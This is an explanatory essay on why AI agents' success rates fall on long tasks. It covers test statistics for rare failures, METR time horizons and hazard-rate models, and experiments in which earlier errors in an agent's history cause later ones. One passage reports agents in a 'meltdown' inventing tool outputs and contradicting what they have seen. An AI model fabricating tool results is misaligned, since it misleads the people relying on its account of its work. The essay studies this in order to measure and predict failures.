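After 300 refunds without a payment to the wrong customer, the upper limit on the error rate is 1%. The real rate may be zero, but the test is also compatible with nearly 1,000 misdirected payments in 100,000 refunds. The shop would need about 3,000 clean runs to lower the limit to one in 1,000, and about 300,000 to lower it to one in 100,000.

The rule also assumes that the test would have caught the failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing medical evidence, advises readers of a trial with no reported side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The same questions apply to an agent's test record. A grader that doesn't compare order numbers will miss every misdirected refund. If it stops checking when the agent sends its final message, it will also miss a problem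 that only appears when another customer complains a week later.

The runs must also be independent samples of the deployed work. If the 300 runs consist of 30 customer requests, each tried ten times, the chance that none involves a gift card is 97%, because repetition adds no new requests. The repeats do help find rare behavior by the agent, such as a typing error it makes once in a hundred attempts at the same request.

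States that are individually rare can also be common as a group. If 200 different complications each arise independently in one refund per thousand, a test of 300 varied refunds will miss about 148 of them. Around 14% of deployed refunds will then contain at least one complication the test missed.

Researchers can sometimes forecast rare failures from a smaller test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. For each test query, they estimate the probability of a harmful answer, which may be above zero even if the model has never given one. They then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities to the even higher ones that a larger set of queries would contain. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86%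 of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also reports reliable forecasts, using 30% of 7,725 queries to predict the risk in the rest.

In both studies, the smaller and larger sets came from the same source, which Jones and colleagues state as an assumption of their method. The method addresses an increase in the number of queries, and they treat a change in the kind of query as a separate problem. Applying the method to the refund agent would also require estimating a failure probability for each whole task, which takes much more computation than estimating one for a single answer.

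### When a state counts as new

A good objection to focusing on states that tests never covered is that almost every long history is new. If each of the 60 steps in a refund had only two equally natural wordings, there would be about 10¹⁸ possible histories, even before counting different names, dates and order numbers. An agent that completes 100,000 refunds without a mistake will have encountered a new history in nearly all of them. A history's absence from the tests is therefore no evidence that the agent will fail.

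Even a small difference from earlier runs matters for software that depends on exact matches. *TRACER* (2026) describes a component that narrows down the tools offered to an agent by looking up the sequence of earlier calls in a tree. One early miss can lead to a sequence that isn't in the tree, and the component then has to fall back on a general similarity search. In some settings, because of this, the component scored better on recorded histories but didn't improve results in free runs. Language models generalise much more widely, so their test and deployment runs have to be compared more coarsely.

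Testers can sort states into kinds. Two states are of the same kind if the same sort of action is right in both, the agent is about equally likely to take it, and a mistake would be about equally serious. For testing purposes, an *unseen state* is one whose kind never came up in the test.

By this standard, a refund on order 51907 is not a new kind of state after a test on order 48213. A spreadsheet row whose number disagrees with the customer's message is a different kind of state from one whose number matches, because the right action is to go back and correct it. A refund of £6,400 may take the same clicks as one of £64, but an error costs a hundred times as much. A redesign that only changes the colour of the order page probably creates no new kind of state, but one that puts the customer's previous order at the top may, because it makes the agent more likely to copy the wrong number.

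Nobody can tell just by looking whether a model will treat two states alike. Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, tested phone agents on recorded tasks in two ways. The first used the recorded history throughout, while the second inserted the model's own actions and reasoning wherever its action had matched the recording. The screens and correct actions were identical, but the share of exactly correct steps was higher in the second test, rising from 59.4% to 63.1% for Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct and only from 60.0% to 60.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A difference that is irrelevant to the task can therefore affect one model but barely affect another, so a grouping of states that worked for the old model may not work for its replacement.

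Even with this better definition, an agent can fail without meeting an unseen state. The kettle refund went wrong at step 12, when the agent mistyped a number in an ordinary situation. Laskar and colleagues' fine-tuned models failed on about half of all decisions, even though they were given correct histories from conversations produced the same way as their training data. A full-run test measures such failures well because the states where they happen come up often.

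Agents also succeed in states that are new to them. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, GPT-4V noticed that a phone number already entered in a form had the wrong format and proposed correcting it. *UItron* (2025) found that phone agents consistently scored higher in live use than on recorded steps, and suggested that live runs let them explore and recover from errors. Live grading also accepts routes that differ from the recorded one, so recovery may explain only part of the difference.

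Unseen states therefore make the failure rate uncertain, but not necessarily high. Let u be the share of deployed runs that reach a kind of state missing from the test, and F the failure rate in the other runs. The overall failure rate then lies between (1 − u)F, if the agent succeeds in every run that reaches an unseen state, and (1 − u)F + u, if it fails in all of those runs. With u = 14%, as in the example of the 200 complications, and F = 2%, the range is 1.7% to 15.7%.

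## How success rates fall as tasks get longer

A common way to estimate an agent's success on a long job from its results on short ones is to multiply. If each of T steps goes right with probability p, the steps are independent and the agent never repairs a mistake, then

P(success) = pᵀ

At 99% per step, the 60-step refund succeeds 55% of the time. Solving for T gives the longest task the agent can complete with a required success rate s:

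T = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Success rate per step (p) | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 21 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

When p is close to 1, ln(p) is about −(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the feasible length. A gain from 99% to 99.5% looks small in a test of single steps, but it raises the length of job the agent can complete half the time from 69 steps to 138. Requiring a higher success rate for the whole task shortens the feasible length just as quickly. An agent that gets 99.9% of steps right completes half of its 693-step jobs, but to complete 99% of its jobs, it must be limited to about 10 steps per job.

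Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the same formula in talks in 2023 to argue that language models of the current kind, which write one token at a time, were doomed. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could fix this.

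The algebra is right, but it assumes that every error is permanent, and a model can sometimes correct a wrong intermediate result. The argument also assumes that every token is equally likely to be wrong and that errors are independent. In practice, most tokens in a program or an email are almost determined by the preceding text, and a model that misreads the request gets many tokens wrong together. When errors cluster this way, more answers are free of errors for the same average error rate.

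The formula can still work if e counts only the errors that the agent never repairs. But e then depends on training and on the harness, and the formula allows it to fall as fast as tasks get longer. To succeed half the time on runs of 100,000 tokens, an agent can make at most about 7 unrepaired errors per million tokens. That is a low rate, and whether models can reach it has to be measured.

### METR's time horizons

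METR's time horizons are the best-known measurements of this kind. For each model, METR fits a curve to the results on its software tasks:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂(t)

where P is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a skilled person. The 50% time horizon is the t at which the two terms on the right cancel. As Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe, about four engineers typically attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks it had no usable timings and relied on an expert's figure instead.

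*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) lists some later estimates: 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. All of these models write one token at a time, so a fixed per-token error rate, e, isn't what limits them.

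The newest estimates are very imprecise. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. METR (2026) counted 31 tasks of eight hours or more among the 228 in its suite, and had timed people on five of them. In May it added Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of roughly 16 hours according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, in the newsletter Faster, Please! On the same day, METR posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR (2026) also reported in March that correcting one mistake in the curve fitting lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

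METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models kept improving on tasks that a program can grade, but did worse on tasks that called for judgement. When asked to design new evaluations for AI models, they produced none that METR's staff found useful.

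Agents succeed less often on companies' own work than METR's benchmark suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates that in October agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March the figures were 23% and 13%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, compared with 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. The 16-minute figure includes Naam's adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests. The human times aren't fully comparable either, because METR times people who are new to the project, and an expert who knows it may be several times faster.

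### A constant failure rate and its revision

A single horizon doesn't tell the shop how its agent will do on a job half as long or twice as long. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple rule for this, based on the hazard rate: the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. Ord suggested that each agent's hazard rate is constant per minute of human working time. Success then decays like a radioactive isotope, with the 50% horizon T₅₀ as its half-life:

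S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

This rule is pᵀ with minutes of human work in place of steps, so nobody has to decide what counts as a step. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The rule predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third as long as the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh and the 99% horizon a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The rule predicts 19 minutes for the 80% horizon, and the difference is within the measurement error.

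People did not fit the constant-hazard rule. They completed about half of METR's tasks at the 1.5-hour mark, so the rule implies about 6% at 12 hours, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the figures might combine people of different ability.

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which has an extra parameter, k, for how the hazard changes:

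S(t) = 2^(−(t/T₅₀)ᵏ)

The hazard at length t is proportional to tᵏ⁻¹. It is constant if k = 1, rises with length if k is above 1, as it does for a machine that wears out, and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones. For people it was about 0.37. Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026. A curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well, but Ord found it convincing that k was significantly below 1 for every model, and put the typical value for models at about 0.6.

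The formula gives these success rates for agents, or people, with the same 50% horizon:

| Length of task | k = 1 (constant hazard) | k = 0.6 (typical model) | k = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the 50% horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Four times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |

A lower k therefore means more success on long tasks and less on short ones. With k = 0.37, the formula gives a 22% success rate at eight times the 50% horizon, close to the human success rate on 12-hour tasks. Newer models had a lower hazard at every task length but about the same k as older ones.

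OpenAI's research tasks show the same slow decline, with success falling from 46% in the shorter group to 35% in the longer one. If the longer tasks take about twice as long, a constant hazard would have cut success to 21%.

### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

A shop that lets an agent send money needs it to succeed far more than half the time, and at high success rates the estimated horizon depends more on the choice of curve than on the data. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours, a constant hazard puts the 99% horizon at about 9 minutes, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 puts it at about half a minute. According to Ord, METR's logistic curve gives a horizon about 20 times as long as the fitted Weibull's.

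Hamilton compared how well the logistic and Weibull curves fitted the results of 14 models, and each curve did better on seven. The two are almost identical between 20% and 80% success, and diverge only where failures are rare. Hamilton estimates that telling them apart at a failure rate of about 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. METR gives similar reasons for not publishing a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, nearly all very short, and the result would be sensitive to faulty tasks. If one task in a hundred is impossible because of a bug, even a perfect agent scores only 99%.

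Even the 80% horizon can be far from what these curves predict. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. A constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, and k = 0.6 predicts 44 minutes. An unusually low k would explain the gap, but Hamilton's estimate of k for this model was similar to those for other models. Ord found this puzzling, though the data for any single model are noisy.

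Human time may also be an uneven measure of task difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 models, allowing difficulty to rise with human time along any smooth increasing curve. They found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes and rises steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A curve that assumes one steady relationship from hours down to minutes is likely to be wrong between 2 and 30 minutes, where many of the 90% and 99% horizons would fall.

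### How a mixture of tasks produces a falling hazard

Hamilton took the low values of k as a sign that agents become less likely to fail as a run goes on. METR's data can't show this, because they record whether each run passed and how long the task takes a human, but not when the agent went wrong. Comparing success rates at one hour and eight hours also means comparing different tasks.

Suppose that at every length, half of the shop's jobs are routine and half are disputes. The agent has a constant hazard on both, with a half-life of 8 hours on routine jobs and 1 hour on disputes. Its overall success rate is then 71% on one-hour jobs, 38% on four-hour jobs and 25% on eight-hour jobs. An analyst who didn't know about the two kinds of job would find that 29% of runs fail in the first hour, but only 9% of the surviving runs fail in the eighth. The agent's hazard on each kind of job is the same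 in both hours. The overall failure rate drops because nearly all the disputes have failed by the eighth hour, so almost all the surviving runs are routine jobs.

Ord pointed out in 2025 that mixing tasks of different difficulty would have this effect, and Hamilton also warns that length and difficulty are hard to separate in METR's data. The tasks do vary in difficulty. On most tasks of around two hours, the GPT-5 agent in METR's tests either always succeeded or always failed. If all tasks had the same hazard rate, it would have succeeded about half the time on each. At OpenAI, success ranged from 79% on monitoring training runs to 25% on writing code for running finished models.

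A k below 1 is therefore compatible with an agent whose hazard stays constant during a run, or even rises, for instance because errors in its history make later ones more likely. The shop can use k to predict average success on a similar mix of jobs, but not to decide whether an agent that has worked for six hours without trouble now needs less supervision.

### Lengthening the same tasks on purpose

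A more direct approach is to make the same kind of task longer and measure how the success rate changes. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, using a benchmark called HORIZON. They measured a task's length by the fewest actions that could complete it, so an agent's wasted steps don't count. In operating-system and database tasks, they inserted steps that the agent couldn't skip, such as permission checks or filtering operations. In web and simulated robot tasks, they joined several separate tasks into one. They ran agents based on GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on more than 700 tasks and collected over 3,100 trajectories.

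Success rates held steady or declined gently over the first extensions, then dropped sharply, in most domains to a level where the models were hard to tell apart. The drop came very early for web tasks and later for operating-system and database tasks, while robot tasks became much harder with even small extensions. A constant hazard would produce the largest losses at the start, so the pattern here suggests a hazard that rises as the task grows. Hamilton found the opposite across METR's mixed tasks.

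But the sharp drop is weak evidence about what happens inside a run. The number of actions in an extension level isn't fixed, and a later extension may add more or harder work than an earlier one. Joining separate tasks also lowers success even if nothing carries over between them. An agent that completes each task 70% of the time completes three in a row 34% of the time and five in a row 17%. METR wouldn't count such a chain as a long task, and treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

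Wang and colleagues also had a language model classify the failures. It attributed 72.5% to problems that arise as the agent works, including misread instructions, bad plans and building on earlier mistakes. The other 27.5% involved lost or ignored information, or false assumptions. In one example, an agent shopping for a new item set the filter correctly but, after a long series of pages, added a refurbished one to the basket. The researchers conclude that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer. They checked the classifier against one person's labels on 40 failed runs and found strong agreement, but two people labelling the same set of runs agreed less with each other.

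### Ten models at four task lengths

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) took the other approach and compared different tasks, but sorted them by subject as well as length. Its 396 tasks cover software, web research and document processing, with 33 tasks for each combination of subject and length. Ten open models attempted every task three times in each of two harnesses, for 23,392 completed runs. The table gives the results for the simpler harness, averaged over the models. The partial scores give credit for finished parts of a task, and a score of 1 means complete success.

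| Human time | Tasks completed | Partial score, software | Partial score, web research | Partial score, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 5–30 minutes | 60% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 30–120 minutes | 51% | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Over 120 minutes | 52% | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Software scores halved, while document scores barely changed. The number of actions probably explains much of the difference. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks that take a person as long need 15 to 25. An agent can read five long documents in five calls, with few chances to make a mistake, while a person needs an hour. The limit on steps per run may also have made the software results look worse. The paper estimates that the longest tasks need about 60 steps, but gives the limit as 50 in one place and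 70 in another.

Models with similar scores on short tasks sometimes differed widely on long ones. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate on the shortest tasks, 95%, but completed only 67% of the longest, while MiniMax M2.5 fell from 94% to 83%.

Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than pᵀ predicts. They treat the 30–120 minute tasks as four times as long as the shortest ones, so they predict a model's success rate on them by raising its rate on the shortest tasks to the fourth power. The prediction for Qwen3 30B is 33%, and the model achieved 22%. But by the same calculation, eight of the ten models did better than predicted, including DeepSeek V3, which achieved 85% against a prediction of 74%. Averaging over easy and hard tasks tends to keep success above what pᵀ predicts, so these results don't show that errors are independent either.

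They also cite the share of runs that ended before the agent finished the first part of the task. For GLM-4.5 Air, this share rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. They see this rise as a sign that one error leads to another, but it could equally mean that the longest tasks are harder from the start.

The paper recommends splitting long jobs into short segments and estimates that this could raise Qwen3 30B's success rate on the longest tasks from 34% to 76%. But 76% is the model's success rate on a single short task, and a split job succeeds only if every segment does. By the pᵀ formula, the model would complete two segments in a row 57% of the time and four 33% of the time. Splitting a job helps if something checks each segment and has the agent redo any that fail.

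Some runs ended in what Khanal and colleagues call a meltdown, in which the agent stops making coherent progress and begins to repeat calls, contradict what it has seen or invent tool outputs. They detect this from the variety of tools in the last five calls, measured by the entropy

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is tool i's share of those calls. The program flags a run when H exceeds 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five steps earlier. On the longest tasks it flagged 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs, typically around step 17, and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's, typically around step 24. For every other model the figure was 4% or less, although DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5 had the best partial scores on those tasks. Khanal and colleagues suggest that stronger models try more ambitious strategies, which sometimes get out of hand.

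The measure may explain the result. Five calls reach 1.711 bits only if they include at least four different tools, and an agent that is working well would meet that condition by searching, reading a file, writing a correction and running the tests. The measure would never flag an agent that repeats one failing call, because its entropy is zero, although a separate check stopped runs that made the same call three times within six steps. The 19% is therefore a poor estimate of how often DeepSeek V3 became incoherent.

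## How earlier errors make later errors likelier

An agent's mistakes stay in its input, as 48231 does after the refund agent types it at step 12. Language models learn to predict text, and in most text the later parts resemble the earlier ones. A page with several spelling mistakes probably contains more of them. A model that has learned this pattern may add more errors to a history full of them. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calls this tendency *self-conditioning*. METR's pass-or-fail results can't reveal it, but Sinha and colleagues tested for it directly.

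### The running-sum experiment

The experiment uses a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn supplies one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and replies with only the new total. If the total is 57 and the next word is worth −64, the correct reply is −7.

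Sinha and colleagues gave this task to open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, from 4 to 32 billion parameters in size. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its sequences. The models were nearly perfect at looking up a word or adding two numbers as separate exercises, but had trouble when they had to do both and keep track of the total.

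A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one error didn't automatically make every later turn count as wrong. Accuracy per turn still fell as the sequences went on, possibly because the input was getting longer or because it contained more errors.

To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Any drop from turn 1 with a fully correct history must come from length, and any further drop when more of the answers are wrong must come from the errors. They found both effects. Length reduced accuracy less in larger models, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But their accuracy fell steadily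 as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, which improves with size, also makes a model pick up a pattern of mistakes.

This is good evidence that errors in the history cause new errors in these models. It is weaker evidence of how much damage the effect does in ordinary use, because a model that rarely makes errors will not often have a history as bad as the artificial ones.

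Showing the model only its most recent turns reduced the problem for Gemma3-12B. This works for a running total because each new total depends only on the last answer and the next word, but a refund agent that saw only its last few steps could lose the customer's order number. When asked to recheck their previous total, Gemma3 models improved at first but used up their context windows sooner, and Qwen3 models often made new arithmetic mistakes.

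### Whether reasoning removes the effect

Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to write out their working before they answer. When Sinha and colleagues turned on reasoning in Qwen3 models, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

The researchers offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, so it may make the model less likely to simply continue the text. The software also removes the working from earlier turns, which may lead the model to approach each turn afresh. The working that the researchers inspected did not refer to earlier answers, which the model doesn't need here because its input still contains the dictionary and all the earlier words. Gemma3 models that wrote out their steps without this training, and kept the old steps in their history, still made more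 errors after earlier ones. Because they differed from the Qwen3 models in both respects, the comparison can't show which explanation is right.

Later work found that reasoning gives only partial protection. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, together with one or two wrong solutions, and told the models to check each solution before writing their own. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 points. These are the results on 13 hard problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, with 16 attempts per problem:

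| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution | Two wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 90% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 82% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67% | 55% | 40% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55% | 31% | 31% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52% | 19% | 21% |

Accuracy usually dropped even when the models were told in the prompt that the solution was wrong. In a puzzle where the goal is to make 24 from four given numbers, the models' new attempts were closer in structure to the wrong solution than attempts made from scratch were.

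Qwen3-32B lost almost half its accuracy, although its model family seemed immune in the running-sum task. The difference is probably due to what the models had to read. The earlier totals in the running-sum task were bare numbers that a model could ignore, whereas Cheng and colleagues gave the models whole arguments to examine. An agent's situation is closer to the second, because it must read its earlier actions and their results to track its progress. However, the wrong solutions came from a few strong open models and were generally not the tested model's own, so the experiment measures the effect of wrong reasoning in the input, whatever its source.

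Two of the strongest models in the table lost only a few points, but other well-known models did much worse in a different test. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put a wrong answer to a problem into the conversation and then asked for a solution to the same problem. Performance dropped by 38% on spatial mathematics and 40% on coding for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across their experiments, it dropped by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. Repeating an old answer to the same question is a narrower fault than making a new mistake on the next step, and an agent processing a refund mostly faces new steps.

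Reasoning may also help by letting a model correct itself before it answers. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* found that, on some step-by-step tasks, reasoning models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary models, though on one logic test the ordinary models recovered more often.

### Errors in the history and errors in the world

An error can also spread without the model making a new one. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, process a ledger and number each record. Over 20 runs of 400 steps, it never miscounted. Serval then raised one of the model's past counts by 10. In all 20 runs, the count was still 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. When a reminder of the true count preceded every message, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps.

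All those wrong counts would be correct under the running-sum experiment's scoring rule, because each adds 1 to the last. The kettle refund goes wrong in the same way, because steps 13 to 16 each follow sensibly from a mistyped number. Wang and colleagues describe agents in the HORIZON benchmark's longer tasks reusing faulty tables, code edits and assumptions as if they were correct. The final answer can then be consistent with everything before it and still be wrong.

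Serval also found some evidence that errors become more frequent later in a run even when the history contains no earlier mistakes. The model had to flag records it had already seen. Among steps with an error-free history, it made 3 flagging errors in 2,682 steps before step 200 and 5 in 385 steps afterwards. These error counts are small, and some of the later steps were harder because the most widely spaced repeats could only occur late in a run.

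Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in more realistic work by reading descriptions of failed runs on three agent benchmarks. They judged that about 48% of failures in ALFWorld (a text simulation of household tasks), 33% in WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 20% in GAIA (a set of research questions) had causes resembling self-conditioning. The descriptions mention agents repeating earlier mistakes or misjudging their progress because of them. But an agent that keeps paging through irrelevant search results may be copying its earlier behaviour or may be unable to find a better approach. Telling these apart would require rerunning the agent with a changed history.

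Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, studied agents that filled a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, using tools to find the right entry for each square. They stopped other agents' runs at 319 points where the grid contained a wrong entry, edited the history or left it alone, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. The score was the share of the next few unfinished or wrong squares that were right at the end.

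| What the model saw | Squares right at the end |
|---|---|
| The original history, including the error | 50% |
| A history edited to show the correct entry, with the wrong one still in the grid | 44% |
| The original history and a note with no useful information | 51% |
| The original history and a note giving the mistake and the correct entry | 66% |

Removing the error from the history made the result worse, which suggests that copying errors from the history wasn't the main problem here. Perhaps the edited history made the square look finished. That can't be the whole explanation, since most of the loss was on other squares, and Pakhomov and colleagues don't know why. The truthful note helped a lot, but it contained an answer that a harness would not normally have.

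Deleting 48231 from the refund agent's history would remove a bad example that the model might copy, but it would leave the false row in the spreadsheet and erase the agent's record of creating it.

### Drift in repeated runs of the same task

These experiments planted or selected the errors. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Wilson Lee (2026) instead studied ordinary runs on Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 office and software tasks that each take about 20 rounds of tool calls. Twenty-two models attempted every task three times. In 515 of 2,286 model-task combinations, the model succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Comparing runs within each combination holds the model and the task fixed, so a mixture of easy and hard tasks can't explain the differences, though it can in METR's data.

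Lee measured how close each run stayed to the usual way of doing the task. A tool counts as usual if it appears in more than half of the successful runs by other families of models. The score is

closeness = (usual tools that the run used) / (all tools that are usual, used in the run, or both)

Suppose successful refunds normally use the order lookup, the policy page, the payment tool and the spreadsheet. A run that uses the first three and a web search has three tools in common with them, out of five used in total, so it scores 0.6. The order of the calls and their inputs don't affect the score.

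Successful runs scored 0.06 higher on average than failed runs by the same model on the same task. A call to a tool outside the usual set also raised the chance that the next call would be outside it by 22.7 percentage points, compared with a baseline of 18.1%. The estimate comes from 35,045 pairs of consecutive calls and allows for some runs using unusual tools more than others throughout. The gap in closeness between successful and failed runs appeared late:

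| Share of the run completed | Gap in closeness |
|---|---|
| 10% | −0.002 |
| 25% | 0.011 |
| 50% | 0.012 |
| 75% | 0.015 |
| 100% | 0.039 |

Only the last two gaps are statistically significant. Lee concludes that drift from the usual path causes failure, and that the drift builds up gradually and reinforces itself rather than starting with one decisive early mistake.

The evidence that unusual calls cause more unusual calls is weaker than it looks, because a run of them can come from a single decision. For example, an agent that decides to read ten pages with an unusual tool makes ten unusual calls in a row. Even if the effect is real, it would fade quickly if each call depended only on the one before it. The 22.7-point increase would shrink to about 5 points for the second call afterwards and 1 point for the third. On average, one unusual call would lead to about 0.3 more, so unusual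 calls would cluster but would not keep multiplying.

The late gap also doesn't show that drift came before failure. In one of Lee's examples, the usual tools for the task fetch data, write a file and declare the job done. A successful run finished in six steps. A failed run made the same first five choices, then switched to a different fetching tool, made 32 more unusual calls and never wrote the file. The failure to write the file both lowered the run's closeness score and caused the run to fail. A gap also has less room to appear early on, because neither run has used many tools yet.

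The measure would also miss many early mistakes. The refund agent typed the wrong order number into the usual spreadsheet and looked it up in the usual payment tool, so its score would not have changed. Lee found almost no correlation (−0.02) between the timing of a run's first unusual call and the run's success. This counts against a single wrong choice of tool being the typical cause of failure. It also counts against compounding, because earlier deviations would have more time to grow and should therefore lead to failure more often.

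Bad luck early in a run could also explain why runs that use unusual tools fail more often. Lee argues that the unusual tools cause the failures, because runs in the same combination differ only in that the model picks its output partly at random. But that randomness affects everything in a run, including the wording of a search. A badly worded search at step 3 could return misleading results that both send the agent to unusual tools and give it a wrong answer, in which case the tools wouldn't have caused the failure. Lee found that the first tool a run chose didn't predict its success, but this doesn't test what the tools returned. Lee acknowledges that an unobserved cause could affect both tool use and failure, and proposes splitting runs at the 75% point and steering one copy back to the usual tools.

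Lee also estimates that restarting the third of runs that had drifted furthest from the usual path by the 75% point would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%, a gain of 8.8 points. Lee didn't restart any runs. The estimate comes from a regression and assumes that the new attempts would be as close to the usual path as successful ones. But a restart is a new attempt, and attempts in the 515 combinations succeeded 49% of the time on average, which suggests a gain of about 4 or 5 points.

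The rule would be harder to use in practice, because the estimate covers only tasks that a model sometimes completes. In 65% of all combinations the model failed every time, so restarting would only add to the cost. Restarting a refund would also leave in place anything the abandoned run had already done, which might include making a payment.

### How long wrong beliefs last

In *World Model Science*, a conference paper released in September 2026, Song and Cai (2027) used logs to infer what agents seemed to believe about their surroundings at each step, such as which object was in which room. They compared these apparent beliefs with the benchmark's own record. In a simulation of a shop's customer service, errors came in longer bursts than they would if they were independent and occurred at the same average rate. The data fit better with a model in which the chance of an error depends on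 whether the previous step had one.

A single mistake can produce a long burst of this kind without self-conditioning, because a wrong belief counts as an error at every step until the agent corrects it. Song and Cai also found that agents often took individually valid actions after their overall picture of the task had become wrong, as the refund agent did.

In ALFWorld, agents usually abandoned wrong beliefs. The estimated probability of leaving a wrong state was 0.97, compared with 0.82 for a successful one, so agents often abandoned correct beliefs too. Leaving one wrong belief also doesn't guarantee that the next is right. The result may not carry over to office work. An agent that looks for an apple in an empty drawer learns at once that it was wrong, but the refund agent finds a real payment under the wrong order number, so it may not notice its mistake.

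Early signs of trouble were a poor guide to which customer-service runs would fail. Given one run that later failed and one that didn't, they identified the failing run about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Task difficulty predicted failure about as well. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) raises the same concern about other monitoring systems, because a system may score well on tests that pool many tasks by recognising hard tasks rather than runs that are going wrong.

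### What dependence does to a forecast

Errors at different steps are not independent. The running-sum experiment shows that one error can cause another, at least in models that don't reason before answering. The studies of agents show that errors cluster in ordinary runs, but this clustering has several possible causes.

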